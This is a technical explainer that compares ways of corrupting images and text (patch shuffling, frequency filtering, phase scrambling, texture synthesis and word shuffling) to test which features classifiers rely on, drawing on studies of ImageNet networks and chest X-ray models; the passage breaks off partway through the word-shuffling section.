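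The choice of photographs is another weakness. For most categories, Burgert and colleagues used the ImageNet images that a ResNet-50 classified with the greatest confidence. This affected the results on unaltered images, where the ResNet-50 with basic training scored 95.4%, the highest of all twelve networks, and the modern version scored 93.1%. On ImageNet as a whole, the modern version scores higher, at about 80% compared with about 74%. Photographs that a network classifies with great confidence probably contain several clear cues, so removing one lowers accuracy only slightly.

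A check on all 1,000 ImageNet classes gives some idea of how much the selection of photographs matters. Average relative accuracy was 62% under the bilateral filter and 24% under the 6 × 6 shuffle, compared with 80% and 28% on the selected photographs. The selection may not explain the whole difference, because distinguishing 1,000 classes is also harder than distinguishing 16. But texture matters more on the full dataset than the main experiment suggests. The network still lost more accuracy from the shuffle than from the filter in 88% of the classes. The exceptions include classes with distinctive textures, such as zebra, spider's web, guacamole and stone wall.

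The comparison between networks has a different problem, which is that some modern training recipes include operations that resemble shuffling. *CutMix* replaces a rectangle of one training photograph with a piece of another, which produces interrupted objects and straight artificial edges. *Random erasing* blanks out a rectangle. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that this resemblance may have affected their results, and the training settings they list make the concern look serious. Under the 6 × 6 shuffle, the eight networks listed with CutMix kept between 44% and 76% of their accuracy, while the four without it kept between 22% and 42%. Random erasing shows no such pattern, since MobileNetV3 was trained with it and did worst of all.

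CutMix may not be the cause, because the training recipes that include it tend to differ in other ways too. Burgert and colleagues also assembled the settings from papers, code and model descriptions, so some entries may be wrong. But the pattern is clear enough that researchers should train a modern network with and without CutMix before taking its tolerance of shuffling as a sign of human-like vision.

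The scoring rule also affects the comparison with people. A network that gave "dog" the highest probability, 0.4, got no credit, though a person equally unsure could still click on "dog". When Burgert and colleagues accepted the most probable category instead, relative accuracy under the 6 × 6 shuffle rose from 28% to 36% for the basic ResNet-50 and from 65% to 75% for ConvNeXtV2, the best convolutional network. This almost closed the gap between ConvNeXtV2 and people, but didn't change the order of the networks they rescored.

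Of the twelve networks, CLIP came closest to people in three of the four conditions and second closest on greyscale images. Burgert and colleagues suggest that learning from captions encourages more human-like representations. However, DeiT, a transformer of the same size trained without captions, was less than 3 points behind CLIP under the 6 × 6 shuffle. CLIP also had far more training images than DeiT, so the captions may not explain even that small lead.

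Part of the dispute is over what counts as texture and what counts as shape. Geirhos and colleagues use "texture" to include small recognisable pieces of objects, provided they repeat across the picture. Burgert and colleagues would count the contours of those pieces as local shape. Either description could fit a network that recognises a cat from patches of fur and the edge of an ear and makes little use of the cat's outline.

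BagNet reaches over 86% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet with its largest windows, which are 33 pixels wide, slightly smaller than the 37-pixel patches of a 6 × 6 grid. Patches of that size therefore contain plenty of information about the label. The basic ResNet-50 nevertheless lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy when those patches were out of order. The information was still in the shuffled images, but this particular network could not use it.

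### Medical and satellite images

In animal photographs, the animal's shape is semantic and the background texture is usually a nuisance, but this division may be different in other fields. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s from scratch on five medical datasets and five sets of satellite and aerial images, using the basic recipe, and applied the same kinds of suppression. They rescaled the results so that 0 is guessing and 1 is accuracy on the original images.

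The medical networks depended most on colour. Converting the images to greyscale caused a large drop in accuracy on most datasets, but not on chest X-rays, which are already grey. Smoothing caused moderate drops on tissue slides and blood cells but had little effect on retinal photographs and skin lesions. The retinal result deserves little weight because that network's accuracy on the original images, averaged over the classes, was only 44%, so it had little room to fall.

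On satellite images, smoothing caused substantial drops in performance on all five datasets, and greyscale conversion caused notable drops. Shuffling had less effect than it did on everyday photographs. These results would make sense if farmland and residential areas have recognisable surface patterns but no characteristic outline.

High accuracy on shuffled satellite images isn't evidence of a shortcut, because shuffling preserves texture, and a field's texture is part of what makes it a field. Under the formal definition, patch shuffling isn't even approximately a semantic corruption for this task. The same accuracy on shuffled bird images would be a reason to suspect that the model relies on the background.

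Pretraining also changes the result. Satellite networks pretrained on ImageNet lost up to 7 percentage points more under shuffling than those trained from scratch, and up to 20 points less under smoothing or greyscale conversion. A test on one network is therefore weak evidence about another trained on the same satellite images from a different starting point.

### The same patches in two arrangements

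A model's accuracy may drop on shuffled photographs because shape is lost, because shuffling adds new edges, or because the images are unfamiliar. The visual-anagram test of Doshi and colleagues avoids this ambiguity by using pairs of coherent pictures that contain the same patches and differ only in how those patches are arranged.

The test has 72 pairs of pictures drawn from nine kinds of animal. The *configural shape score* is the share of pairs in which the network classifies both pictures correctly. Independent guesses among the nine categories would get both right in 1 pair out of 81, or 1.2%. Unlike in the cue-conflict experiment, a network can't raise its score just by ignoring texture, because it must still identify the animal from the arrangement.

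| Network | Training | ImageNet accuracy | Configural shape score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | Labelled images | 61.3% | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Labelled images | – | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | Labelled images | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images without labels | 84.1% | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images with captions | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | Images with captions | – | 77.8% |

The two B/16 networks have the same basic architecture and almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, but one gets 17 pairs right and the other 56. ImageNet accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a network can use the arrangement of parts. Being a transformer is not enough either, since the ViT gets only five more pairs right than ResNet-50, a difference that could easily be chance. This agrees with Burgert and colleagues' shuffling results, in which the ViT behaved much like a ResNet-50 with modern training.

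In a vision transformer, image squares exchange information through an operation called attention. Doshi and colleagues also restricted attention in DINOv2, one layer at a time, so that each square could exchange information only with squares one or two steps away. This lowered the score sharply in the middle layers. Blocking only the nearby squares made little difference. The labelled-image ViT depended less on distant squares, as expected from its low score.

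In a second analysis, Doshi and colleagues compared the networks' internal representations of different pictures. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, two pictures made from the same patches had similar representations even when they showed different animals. By the last layers, two wolves made from different patches had more similar representations than a wolf and an elephant made from the same patches. In ResNet-50, pictures made from the same patches continued to have the most similar representations through the last layer.

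The anagram test also has limits. Its pictures imitate paintings in black paint on a grey background, so a network that handles paintings badly will score low even if it uses shape well in photographs. A high score is therefore easier to interpret than a low one. The networks also classified the pictures in different ways. SigLIP matched images to written category names, while most of the others used classifiers trained on ImageNet labels. The test covers only nine kinds of animal, in pictures that one image generator could make.

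Anagrams test whether a network can use the global arrangement of an image, while shuffling tests how much the network needs it. CLIP kept three quarters of its accuracy when the patches of a photograph were out of order, yet the related models SigLIP and EVA-CLIP are among the best at using the order of patches. If CLIP resembles them in this respect, it may use shape when shape is available and rely on other cues when it isn't, so its tolerance of shuffling doesn't mean that it ignores shape. All of these models match images to text, and the results may not carry over to systems that answer questions about images in sentences.

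Across the 86 networks, the configural shape score from the anagram test had a correlation of 0.76 with reliance on the object rather than the background. For shape bias, the cue-conflict score, the correlation was only 0.32. The anagram score is therefore the better predictor of how much a network relies on backgrounds, though a correlation across networks doesn't show that better shape processing causes a network to use the background less.

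### When shape bias and shuffling disagree

Kihara and colleagues measured shape bias and accuracy on shuffled images for nine versions of ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. The version trained on a mixture of ordinary and stylised ImageNet images had a shape bias of 0.428, about twice the ordinary version's 0.212. Both versions lost similar amounts of accuracy on shuffled images at every grid tested. This suggests that shape bias does not measure dependence on the whole outline, since a network that depended more on the outline should lose more accuracy when the image is shuffled.

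The network that had learned to imitate an event-camera model had a lower shape bias than the stylised version, at 0.375, but its accuracy fell faster as the patches got smaller. The stylised network therefore uses shape more than the event-trained one when judged by shape bias, but less when judged by shuffling. Kihara and colleagues also retrained the event-trained and ordinary networks with a stronger recipe that did not include CutMix, and the event-trained one still lost more accuracy. With a 4 × 4 grid, it kept 53% of its accuracy, while the ordinary network kept 71%.

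Part of the reason may be that the cue-conflict pictures and the stylised training images both come from style transfer. Kihara and colleagues note that the cue-conflict test is therefore close to the stylised network's training conditions. The network has learned that texture added by style transfer doesn't predict the label, so it ignores the elephant skin. A shuffled photograph keeps its natural texture, which did predict the label in the ordinary half of the training images, so the network hasn't learned to ignore it.

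The anagram results fit this explanation. Doshi and colleagues found that training on stylised images greatly raised shape bias but barely raised the configural shape score. They also mapped which parts of an image most influenced a ResNet-50 trained this way, and these were often small, richly textured fragments rather than the whole object. Two other methods, training against deliberately misleading noise and keeping only the most active units in each layer, also raised shape bias without improving the configural shape score.

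Training a network only on stylised images can force it to use long-range structure. BagNets, which use only small windows of an image, did badly on stylised images even when trained on nothing else, which shows that small windows are not enough to classify them well. But a network trained on both stylised images and photographs can learn a different way of classifying each, and a cue-conflict score mostly reflects how it classifies the stylised ones.

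## Filtering frequencies, scrambling phase and synthesising textures

Patch shuffling breaks an image up by position, while other corruptions act on its patterns. Frequency filtering removes patterns of a chosen size, phase scrambling shifts them out of alignment with each other, and texture synthesis builds a new image that shares some of the original's statistics. Filtering and phase scrambling both use the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves.

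### An image as a sum of waves

The brightness along any row of pixels equals a constant plus a sum of regular waves. Each wave has a *spatial frequency*, which is the number of full cycles it makes along the row. On a row of 224 pixels, a wave of frequency 4 has crests 56 pixels apart, and one of frequency 56 has crests 4 pixels apart. Low frequencies represent coarse patterns, such as the shading of a sky, and high frequencies represent fine ones, such as the barbs of a feather. A wave's *amplitude* is its strength, and its *phase* is the position of its crests.

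The discrete Fourier transform finds the amplitudes and phases. For brightness values x₀ to x_{N−1}, it computes one number for each frequency k from 0 to N−1:

X_k = Σₙ xₙ e^(−2πikn/N) = A_k e^(iφ_k)

Here i is the square root of −1, so X_k is a complex number, which stores both the amplitude A_k and the phase φ_k. The transform itself loses no information, because the inverse transform, xₙ = (1/N) Σ_k X_k e^(2πikn/N), returns the original row exactly.

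Take the row [1, 0, 0, 0], a single bright pixel. Its four amplitudes are all 1 and its phases are all 0. Written as waves, the row is the sum of

- a constant, [0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25];
- a wave with one cycle, [0.5, 0, −0.5, 0];
- a wave with two cycles, [0.25, −0.25, 0.25, −0.25].

There are three parts rather than four because X₁ and X₃ describe the same wave. The waves all have a crest at the first pixel, where they add up to 1, and they cancel everywhere else. Spots and edges in photographs arise in the same way, where waves of many frequencies line up.

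For a whole image, each wave also has a direction, and the transform gives a grid of as many complex numbers as there are pixels. By convention, the zero frequency, which represents the average brightness, goes in the centre, so coarse patterns lie near the centre and fine ones near the border. The *power spectrum* is the set of squared amplitudes, without the phases. In most photographs, the low frequencies hold most of the power.

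Phase matters more than amplitude for recognising objects. Oppenheim and Lim described the standard demonstration in *The Importance of Phase in Signals* (1981), in which an image built from the amplitudes of one picture and the phases of another looks mostly like the one that supplied the phases.

### Low-pass and high-pass filters

A frequency filter deletes some of the waves and keeps the rest. Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), in *Reading Race*, used these steps on chest X-rays:

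1. Compute the Fourier transform of the image, with the zero frequency in the centre.
2. Draw a circle of diameter d around the centre.
3. For a *low-pass* filter, set everything outside the circle to zero. For a *high-pass* filter, set everything inside it to zero.
4. Apply the inverse transform to get an image again.

A *band-pass* filter keeps only the ring between two circles, and a *notch* filter deletes only that ring.

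| | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter |
|---|---|---|
| Shading and average brightness | Keeps | Removes |
| Outline of a large object | Keeps, but blurred | Often keeps, as thin lines |
| Sharp edges | Removes the sharpness | Keeps |
| Fine texture | Removes | Keeps |

High-pass images often still show outlines because a sharp edge contains waves of every frequency, so part of the edge remains after the low ones are deleted. The four-pixel row is a small example. Deleting only the constant gives [0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25], in which the bright pixel still stands out. Deleting the one-cycle wave as well gives [0.25, −0.25, 0.25, −0.25], in which the first pixel looks the same as the third. To hide an outline with a high-pass filter, a tester must therefore delete much more than the coarse shading.

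A filter removes the waves outside the band it passes and keeps the exact amplitude and phase of those within it, so the remaining waves still line up as they did before. Filtering also changes the pixel histogram, because each pixel value is now a sum of fewer waves. Shuffling the pixels leaves the histogram unchanged, because it moves the values without altering them.

Cutting the spectrum off sharply also adds patterns that weren't in the original. If we keep only the constant and the one-cycle wave, the row becomes [0.75, 0.25, −0.25, 0.25], which dips below zero. In photographs, such dips appear as ripples beside strong edges. Gaussian blur avoids most of these ripples because it weakens high frequencies gradually. With a standard deviation of 2 pixels, it halves the amplitude of waves about 11 pixels long and weakens shorter waves more.

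Burgert and colleagues measured how much texture and edge structure such smoothing leaves, on the scale where 1 means unchanged. Gaussian blur of this strength scored 0.349 for texture and 0.662 for edges. Box blur, which replaces each pixel with the average of its neighbourhood, removed more texture (0.193) but also more edge structure (0.363). They chose the bilateral filter for their main experiments because it keeps more of the edges.

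### Hiding the heart in chest X-rays

Low-pass filtering is the natural way to remove meaning carried by fine texture. Puli and colleagues instead wanted to hide a large object, the heart, and keep the marks that each hospital's scanner leaves on an X-ray. They reasoned that the heart, which appears as a bright region with little variation inside it, consists mainly of low frequencies, so they set those to zero and kept the high ones.

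They illustrate the filter at sizes 14, 56 and 112 on images 224 pixels wide, and judge that the heart is corrupted at 56. If the size is the width of a square block in the centre of the frequency grid, size 56 deletes waves about 8 pixels or longer. Their experiments use sizes from 112 to 196. The largest would delete about 77% of all frequencies and leave little except patterns that repeat about every 2 pixels.

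The argument about low frequencies fits the inside of the heart better than its border. Radiologists usually judge whether a heart is enlarged by comparing its width with that of the chest, and the border between the heart and the dark lungs is an edge. If filtering leaves a faint line there, that might be enough to measure the width. Puli and colleagues chose this kind of filter by reasoning about the heart, and chose its size by the validation accuracy of the classifiers they corrected with the filtered images. They report no test of how much of the heart survives filtering, though they ran a comparable test on shuffled images of birds.

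They also used an *intensity filter*, which needs no Fourier transform. It sets every pixel brighter than a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. With a threshold of 0.6, brightness values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 become 0.2, 0.5 and 0. Since the heart is bright, the filter deletes it if the threshold is low enough. In their example, the heart looks corrupted once the filter removes everything above 40% of full brightness.

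This filter has a similar weakness. If it deletes the heart and leaves the darker lungs, the hole can have the shape of the heart. It can also delete the nuisance, since some scanners render the air in the lungs as white. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that both filters fail when the semantic features and the nuisance share frequencies or brightness. When they used the corruptions to correct other classifiers, the intensity filter was the only one whose results depended strongly on its setting.

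### Reading race from filtered X-rays

A study of race in medical images shows that judging a filter by eye is unreliable. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), the published version of *Reading Race*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained image networks to predict patients' self-reported race. They treat race as a social, political and legal construct. Radiologists generally believe they can't identify a patient's race from an X-ray.

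The filtering experiments used MIMIC-CXR, a set of 228,915 chest X-rays from 53,073 patients. Gichoya and colleagues scored the networks by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen member of a group than to a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. On unfiltered images, a ResNet-34 identified Asian patients with an AUC of 0.986, Black patients with 0.982 and White patients with 0.981. Networks trained at one hospital reached AUCs from 0.914 to 0.983 on X-rays from others.

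They then filtered the images and trained new networks on the filtered versions. With low-pass filtering, performance fell substantially only at a diameter of about 10, where the images were already very blurred. With high-pass filtering, performance was still high at a diameter of about 100, where the images showed no recognisable anatomy and the radiologists on the team could not tell that they were X-rays.

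Banerjee and colleagues also report the band-pass and notch results, which are more informative. The table gives AUCs for White patients. The network, a DenseNet-121, scored 0.94 for this group on unfiltered images. The wavelengths are correct only if the filter acted on images 224 pixels wide, the network's input size.

| Ring (diameters) | Length of the waves in it | AUC with only this ring | AUC without this ring |
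|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 25 | 18–45 pixels | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 25 to 50 | 9–18 pixels | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 50 to 75 | 6–9 pixels | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 100 to 125 | 3.6–4.5 pixels | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 125 to 150 | 3–3.6 pixels | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| 10 to 150 | 3–45 pixels | 0.91 | 0.82 |

One caption calls the diameter the radius of the filter, which would make all the waves half as long as listed, but the pattern would be the same. The network can predict race well above chance from any one narrow ring, yet deleting any one ring makes little difference. Even with all the waves between diameters 10 and 150 removed, the network reached 0.82 using the two ends of the spectrum.

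The information is redundant across frequency bands, so a network that loses one band can learn to use another. A band can therefore be sufficient without being necessary. A band-pass filter tests whether a band is sufficient, while a notch filter tests whether it is necessary, so a tester who had used only notch filters might have concluded that no band mattered.

Shrinking an image also removes high frequencies. The AUCs were still 0.95 or higher at 160 × 160 pixels, but fell to between 0.63 and 0.66 at 4 × 4 pixels. Gichoya and colleagues also removed the brightest details, such as dense bone, by clipping pixels at 60% brightness. Clipping lowers brighter pixels to the threshold, whereas Puli and colleagues' filter would set them to zero. The AUC for Black patients was still 0.960 on MIMIC-CXR, although Gichoya and colleagues had no way to check whether traces of bone remained.

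Blurring seemed much more damaging when Banerjee and colleagues blurred only the test images and gave them to a network trained on sharp ones. The published article reports AUCs between 0.64 and 0.72, and a table in the earlier version gives 0.59 to 0.64. Networks trained on low-pass images did well without fine detail, so these low AUCs don't show that race information depends on it. The gap is what one would expect if the network trained on sharp images hadn't learned to use the coarse information. However, the blur may have been stronger than most of the low-pass filters, so the two tests aren't directly comparable.

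What the networks detect remains unclear. Gichoya and colleagues tried to predict race from other patient data, without images. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave at most 0.65. These factors don't explain the result in any simple way, but they may still contribute. The AUC was only 0.75 for a network trained on data in which every group had the same distribution of diseases. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks given ultrasound videos of the heart predicted age and sex accurately, but predicted race less accurately and did not generalise well between institutions. It attributes the race predictions to other known differences between the patient groups. Ultrasound and X-rays record different things, so this result doesn't refute the X-ray findings, but it makes an explanation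 through such differences more plausible.

Race can be a nuisance variable in diagnosis because its relation to disease labels may differ between hospitals. Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained to detect disease, froze it, and trained a new final layer to predict race from its internal features. The new layer did so with an AUC between 0.80 and 0.86, so the network had learned features that reveal race, though this doesn't show that it used them to diagnose disease.

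When designing corruptions, how a high-pass image looks to a person is an unreliable guide to what a network can learn from it. In Puli and colleagues' filtered example, the heart looks corrupted to a person, but Gichoya and colleagues' networks extracted information from images that looked meaningless to radiologists. An image that looks thoroughly corrupted can therefore still contain a lot of information about the patient that a network can use, perhaps including the size of the heart.

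### Frequency shortcuts

The X-ray filters removed whole circles or rings of frequencies, but a network may depend on a scattered set, in particular directions and at particular scales. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) call such a set a *frequency shortcut* if it is small but still enough for the network to classify a category correctly. They searched for shortcuts in networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so this is a fixed-model test.

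Trying every combination of frequencies is impossible, so the search goes from coarse to fine:

1. Divide the frequency grid into large blocks, 56 × 56 frequencies each.
2. Draw many random selections that contain 60% of the blocks.
3. For each selection, filter a sample of training images so that only those frequencies remain, and measure the network's error on each category.
4. Keep the selections with the lowest error for each category.
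5. Divide these into smaller blocks and repeat, down to blocks of 2 × 2.

Each of the six rounds keeps 60% of the frequencies left by the previous one, so the final selection contains 0.6⁶, or about 5%, of all frequencies. Wang and colleagues needed 220 hours for the 1,000 ImageNet categories, and estimate that an older method, which removes one frequency at a time, would have taken 8,500 hours. The older method also misses frequencies that matter only in combination. On a set of ten categories, a ResNet-18 recognised 88% of airliners and 90% of oxen with the frequencies found by the new search, compared with 8% and 2% with those found by the older method.

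The most striking of the 1,000 categories is "window screen", the wire mesh that keeps insects out. A ResNet-18 recognised 66% of the unfiltered photographs but 94% of those filtered to keep only the selected 5% of frequencies. Wang and colleagues conclude that the network relies mainly on these frequencies and has not learned other features of the category.

The 94% score may be weak evidence of how the network recognises real window screens, because it was measured only on photographs of them. An image that contains only a few selected waves may look like a mesh whatever it showed originally. If so, the network would label almost any image filtered in this way "window screen". The control is to apply the same filter to photographs of other categories and count how many receive that label.

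Even if the network does rely on these frequencies, that isn't necessarily a mistake. A window screen is defined by its mesh, so the mesh's regular pattern is a semantic feature. "Shortcut" here means only that the network needs few frequencies, whether or not their relation to the label changes.

The effect of shortcuts on new images depends on whether those images preserve texture. Wang and colleagues divided the categories into those with shortcuts and those without. Networks did better on the categories with shortcuts when tested on newly collected photographs and on photographs with added noise, blur or weather effects. They did worse on those categories when tested on cartoons, paintings and toys, and there was little difference on sketches. This makes sense if most shortcuts correspond to textures, which survive noise better than redrawing. The results also mean that a network can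 score well on a robustness test because the test happens to preserve its shortcuts.

Relying on shortcuts also doesn't prevent a network from learning other features. CCT, a compact transformer that begins with convolutional layers, had the most shortcuts of the four networks tested. It scored about the same as ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet photographs (80.6% and 80.1%), but higher on the degraded ones (57.7% and 48.9%). The two networks differ in many other ways, so the shortcuts may not explain why CCT was more robust.

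Wang and colleagues go further and call frequency shortcuts an explicit cause of texture bias in ImageNet networks. Their evidence does not establish this, because categories with a distinctive texture would be easy to classify from a few frequencies and hard to recognise in a cartoon whether or not frequency shortcuts caused the texture bias. Burgert and colleagues' results also cast doubt on a general bias towards texture. Both findings can hold if texture is decisive for some categories, such as window screens and zebras, while local shape matters more for most.

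### Phase scrambling

Phase scrambling keeps every amplitude and randomises the phases. If an image has amplitudes A(u, v) and phases φ(u, v), where u and v count the cycles across and down the image, the scrambled image is

x′ = F⁻¹[ A(u, v) · e^(i(φ(u, v) + θ(u, v))) ]

F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, and θ(u, v) is a random angle between 0 and 360 degrees. The angles can't all be independent. In any image made of real numbers, the frequencies (u, v) and (−u, −v) describe the same wave and have opposite phases. The random angles must respect this:

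θ(−u, −v) = −θ(u, v)

When phase is scrambled, each frequency and its negative must get opposite angles, or the result contains imaginary numbers and isn't an image. A few frequencies, including zero, are their own negatives, so their angles must be 0 or 180 degrees. Testers keep the zero frequency's angle at 0 to preserve the average brightness. The other angles can simply be taken from the Fourier transform of an image of random noise, which meets the remaining conditions automatically. For colour photographs, the red, green and blue channels should get the same angles, because different angles would misalign the channels and produce coloured speckle that the original didn't have.

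The row [1, 0, 0, 0] again makes a small example. Its transform is [1, 1, 1, 1]. Suppose the random angle for frequency 1 is 90 degrees. Frequency 3 is its partner, so its angle is −90 degrees, and we leave frequencies 0 and 2 alone. The transform becomes [1, i, 1, −i]. In terms of waves, the one-cycle wave has moved by a quarter of a cycle, from [0.5, 0, −0.5, 0] to [0, −0.5, 0, 0.5]. Adding the unchanged constant and two-cycle wave gives

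[0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5]

All four amplitudes are still 1, so the power spectrum is the same. The *autocorrelation*, which measures how similar the row is to a shifted copy of itself, is also the same. It is computed by shifting the row by some number of pixels, wrapping around at the end, then multiplying it pixel by pixel with the original and adding up the products. Both rows give 1 for no shift and 0 for every other shift. The autocorrelations must match because the power spectrum and the autocorrelation determine each other.

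The single-pixel spot disappears because the waves no longer share a crest. In a photograph, edges disappear for the same reason, and with them the outlines of objects. Textures that depend on sharp detail, such as brickwork or feathers, disappear too. A phase-scrambled photograph usually looks like clouds or uneven grain.

The pixel histogram also changes. The original row had one 1 and three 0s, while the scrambled one has three values of 0.5 and one of −0.5. In a large image, each pixel becomes the sum of thousands of waves with random phases, so the histogram tends towards a bell curve whatever its original shape.

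Negative brightness is also a practical problem, because an image file can't store it. Clipping the −0.5 to 0 gives [0.5, 0, 0.5, 0.5], whose amplitudes are 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. This changes the power spectrum and raises the average brightness from 0.25 to 0.375. Testers can avoid clipping by first reducing the contrast of all their images, including the unscrambled ones used for comparison.

Another artefact comes from the image borders. The Fourier transform treats an image as if its left border joined its right and its top joined its bottom. Where a bright sky meets dark ground this way, the join creates a strong edge that isn't in the photograph, and scrambling spreads its power across the whole picture. Fading the image to a uniform grey near the borders reduces this.

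A classifier can still learn about an object's width from a phase-scrambled image. Moving the bright pixel to [0, 1, 0, 0] leaves the amplitudes at 1, so scrambling hides its position completely. But the wider object [1, 1, 0, 0] has amplitudes of about 2, 1.4, 0 and 1.4, so a classifier could tell it from a narrow one after any amount of scrambling. Phase scrambling may therefore fail to hide an enlarged heart, which is recognised by its width.

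The power spectrum also captures the direction of patterns in an image. Bamboo stems are vertical and ripples on a lake are mostly horizontal, so phase-scrambled Waterbirds backgrounds might still differ in the direction of their texture, which would help a tester who wants to preserve the background. A nuisance that depends on position, such as a hospital's marker in one corner of an X-ray, would lose its position and probably become unreadable.

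### Texture synthesis

Texture synthesis preserves more of an image than phase scrambling, which preserves too little to reproduce most textures. It starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until chosen statistics match those of the original image. These statistics are averages over the whole image, so they describe which patterns occur and which occur together, but not where they occur.

Portilla and Simoncelli (2000), in *A Parametric Texture Model Based on Joint Statistics of Complex Wavelet Coefficients*, chose the statistics by hand. They split an image into bands, each of which responds to patterns of one size and one direction. With four sizes and four directions, the model has 710 statistics, in four groups:

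- the distribution of pixel values, described by its range, mean, variance and two measures of its shape;
- the autocorrelation over short distances, which captures regular repetition;
- correlations between the strengths of different bands, which show, for instance, that fine and coarse vertical patterns tend to occur at the same places;
- the relative phase of neighbouring sizes, which helps to distinguish edges from lines and reproduce shading.

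The program adjusts the noise image to match each group in turn. Each adjustment slightly disturbs the earlier matches, so the program repeats the cycle until the image stops changing much. The correlations between bands, which phase scrambling destroys, let the method reproduce textures that contain edges, such as brickwork.

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, took the statistics from a trained image classifier, VGG-19. Each layer of the network contains many filters, and each filter gives a response at every position in the image. If F_ik is the response of filter i at position k, the method computes, for each pair of filters,

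G_ij = Σ_k F_ik F_jk

The result is a *Gram matrix*. An entry is large if its two filters respond strongly at the same positions. For example, filter 1 might respond to green and filter 2 to vertical lines. In a picture of grass, both respond in the same places, so G₁₂ is large. If a picture has green areas in one half and vertical lines in the other, G₁₂ is close to zero. Because the sum runs over all positions, G would stay the same if the positions were shuffled and each kept its own set of filter responses.

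The program then adds up the squared differences between the Gram matrices of the noise image and the original over several layers. It works out how each pixel affects this difference, changes all the pixels slightly to reduce it, and repeats. Gatys and colleagues' full model matches about 852,000 statistics, and a reduced version that uses fewer layers matches about 177,000. Style transfer, which produced the cue-conflict pictures of cats with elephant skin, matches the same statistics while preserving the layout of another picture.

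When the program uses a photograph of an object as its source, the result is a jumble of the object's surfaces and parts. People find such images hard to recognise, but some networks do not. Brendel and Bethge tested VGG-16, a network similar to VGG-19, on ImageNet photographs treated this way, and its top-5 accuracy fell only from about 90% to about 79%. Gatys and colleagues had also trained a simple classifier on the Gram matrices alone. When it used matrices from the later layers, its accuracy came close to that of VGG-19.

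These results are good evidence that VGG networks can classify most ImageNet photographs without the global arrangement of parts. They are weaker evidence about networks in general, because the synthetic images match the originals in the features of a VGG network. A related network may therefore respond to both in much the same way, but one that computes different features might classify the synthetic images much less accurately.

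The results also do not show that surface texture alone is enough. Filters in the later layers respond to large regions, so matching them can reproduce whole eyes, wheels or beaks in the wrong places. Under Burgert and colleagues' definitions, much of this would count as local shape. Texture synthesis with late layers is therefore a poor semantic corruption for most object categories, because the statistics it preserves are nearly enough to identify the object. Using only the early layers, or Portilla and Simoncelli's statistics, removes more of the parts but may also simplify the background that the tester wants to keep.

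### What each method preserves

The table compares the methods before any clipping or rescaling of pixel values. "Local texture" means fine surface pattern, including sharp detail. The entries for texture synthesis assume that the program has closely matched its target statistics.

| Method | Average brightness | Pixel histogram | Power spectrum | Local texture | Global shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
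| Patch shuffling | Exactly | Exactly | Roughly | Exactly within each patch | Not at all with small patches, roughly with large ones |
| Low-pass filter | Exactly | Roughly | Exactly below the cut-off, not at all above | Not at all | Roughly, as a blurred form |
| High-pass filter | Not at all | Not at all | Exactly above the cut-off, not at all below | Roughly | Roughly, often as thin lines |
| Intensity filter | Not at all | Exactly for pixels below the threshold | Not at all | Exactly in areas darker than the threshold | Roughly, if the deleted area leaves a hole |
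| Phase scrambling | Exactly | Not at all | Exactly | Not at all, except for coarseness and direction | Not at all, though size can affect the spectrum |
| Texture synthesis, Portilla and Simoncelli | Roughly | Roughly | Roughly | Roughly | Not at all |
| Texture synthesis, Gatys and colleagues | Roughly | Roughly | Roughly | Roughly | Not at all, though parts of objects can survive |

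## Shuffling words and n-grams

Text has a counterpart to patch shuffling. An *n-gram* is a run of n consecutive words, and n-gram randomisation cuts a sentence into such runs and puts them in random order. With n = 1, every word moves separately. Puli and colleagues use these steps:

1. Split the sentence into words.
2. Group the words into runs of n. If n doesn't divide the number of words, one shorter run remains.
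3. Put all the runs, including the short one, in random order and join them into a new sentence.

In natural language inference, they shuffle the premise and the hypothesis separately, so the classifier can still tell which words came from which sentence.

When a sentence's length is not a multiple of n, splitting it into runs of n words leaves one shorter run. With n = 3, "Jon speaks but Bob does not speak" splits into "Jon speaks but", "Bob does not" and "speak". If the short run always stayed at the end, the last word of many sentences would never move, and a classifier could learn to rely on it. Puli and colleagues therefore let the short run fall anywhere.

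They also shuffle the words before the tokenizer splits the text into *tokens*, the units a language network processes. A token is often a whole word, but rarer words are split into several tokens. In *Language Re-generation*, Mohammadi, Frank and colleagues (2026) shuffled tokens instead of words, and one of their examples turns "Having ascertained" into "ascert. Havingained". Shuffling tokens breaks up some words as well as changing the word order, so either could cause a drop in accuracy.

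Shuffling whole words destroys the meaning that order carries, such as who did what to whom and which part of the sentence a "not" applies to. Each word keeps its own sense, and the word counts stay the same, whereas replacing words at random would change the counts. As with patches, only the unordered collection of shuffled words or n-grams remains.

### One sentence at four settings

"Jon speaks but Bob does not" has six words and five pairs of neighbouring words. The table shows what happens to them.

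| n | Runs | Possible orders | Pairs certain to stay together | Pairs together on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 720 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4.5 |

With n = 1, one of the 720 orders is "Bob speaks but Jon does not", a fluent sentence that contradicts the hypothesis "Jon speaks". No classifier can tell from the shuffled words which of the two premises they came from.

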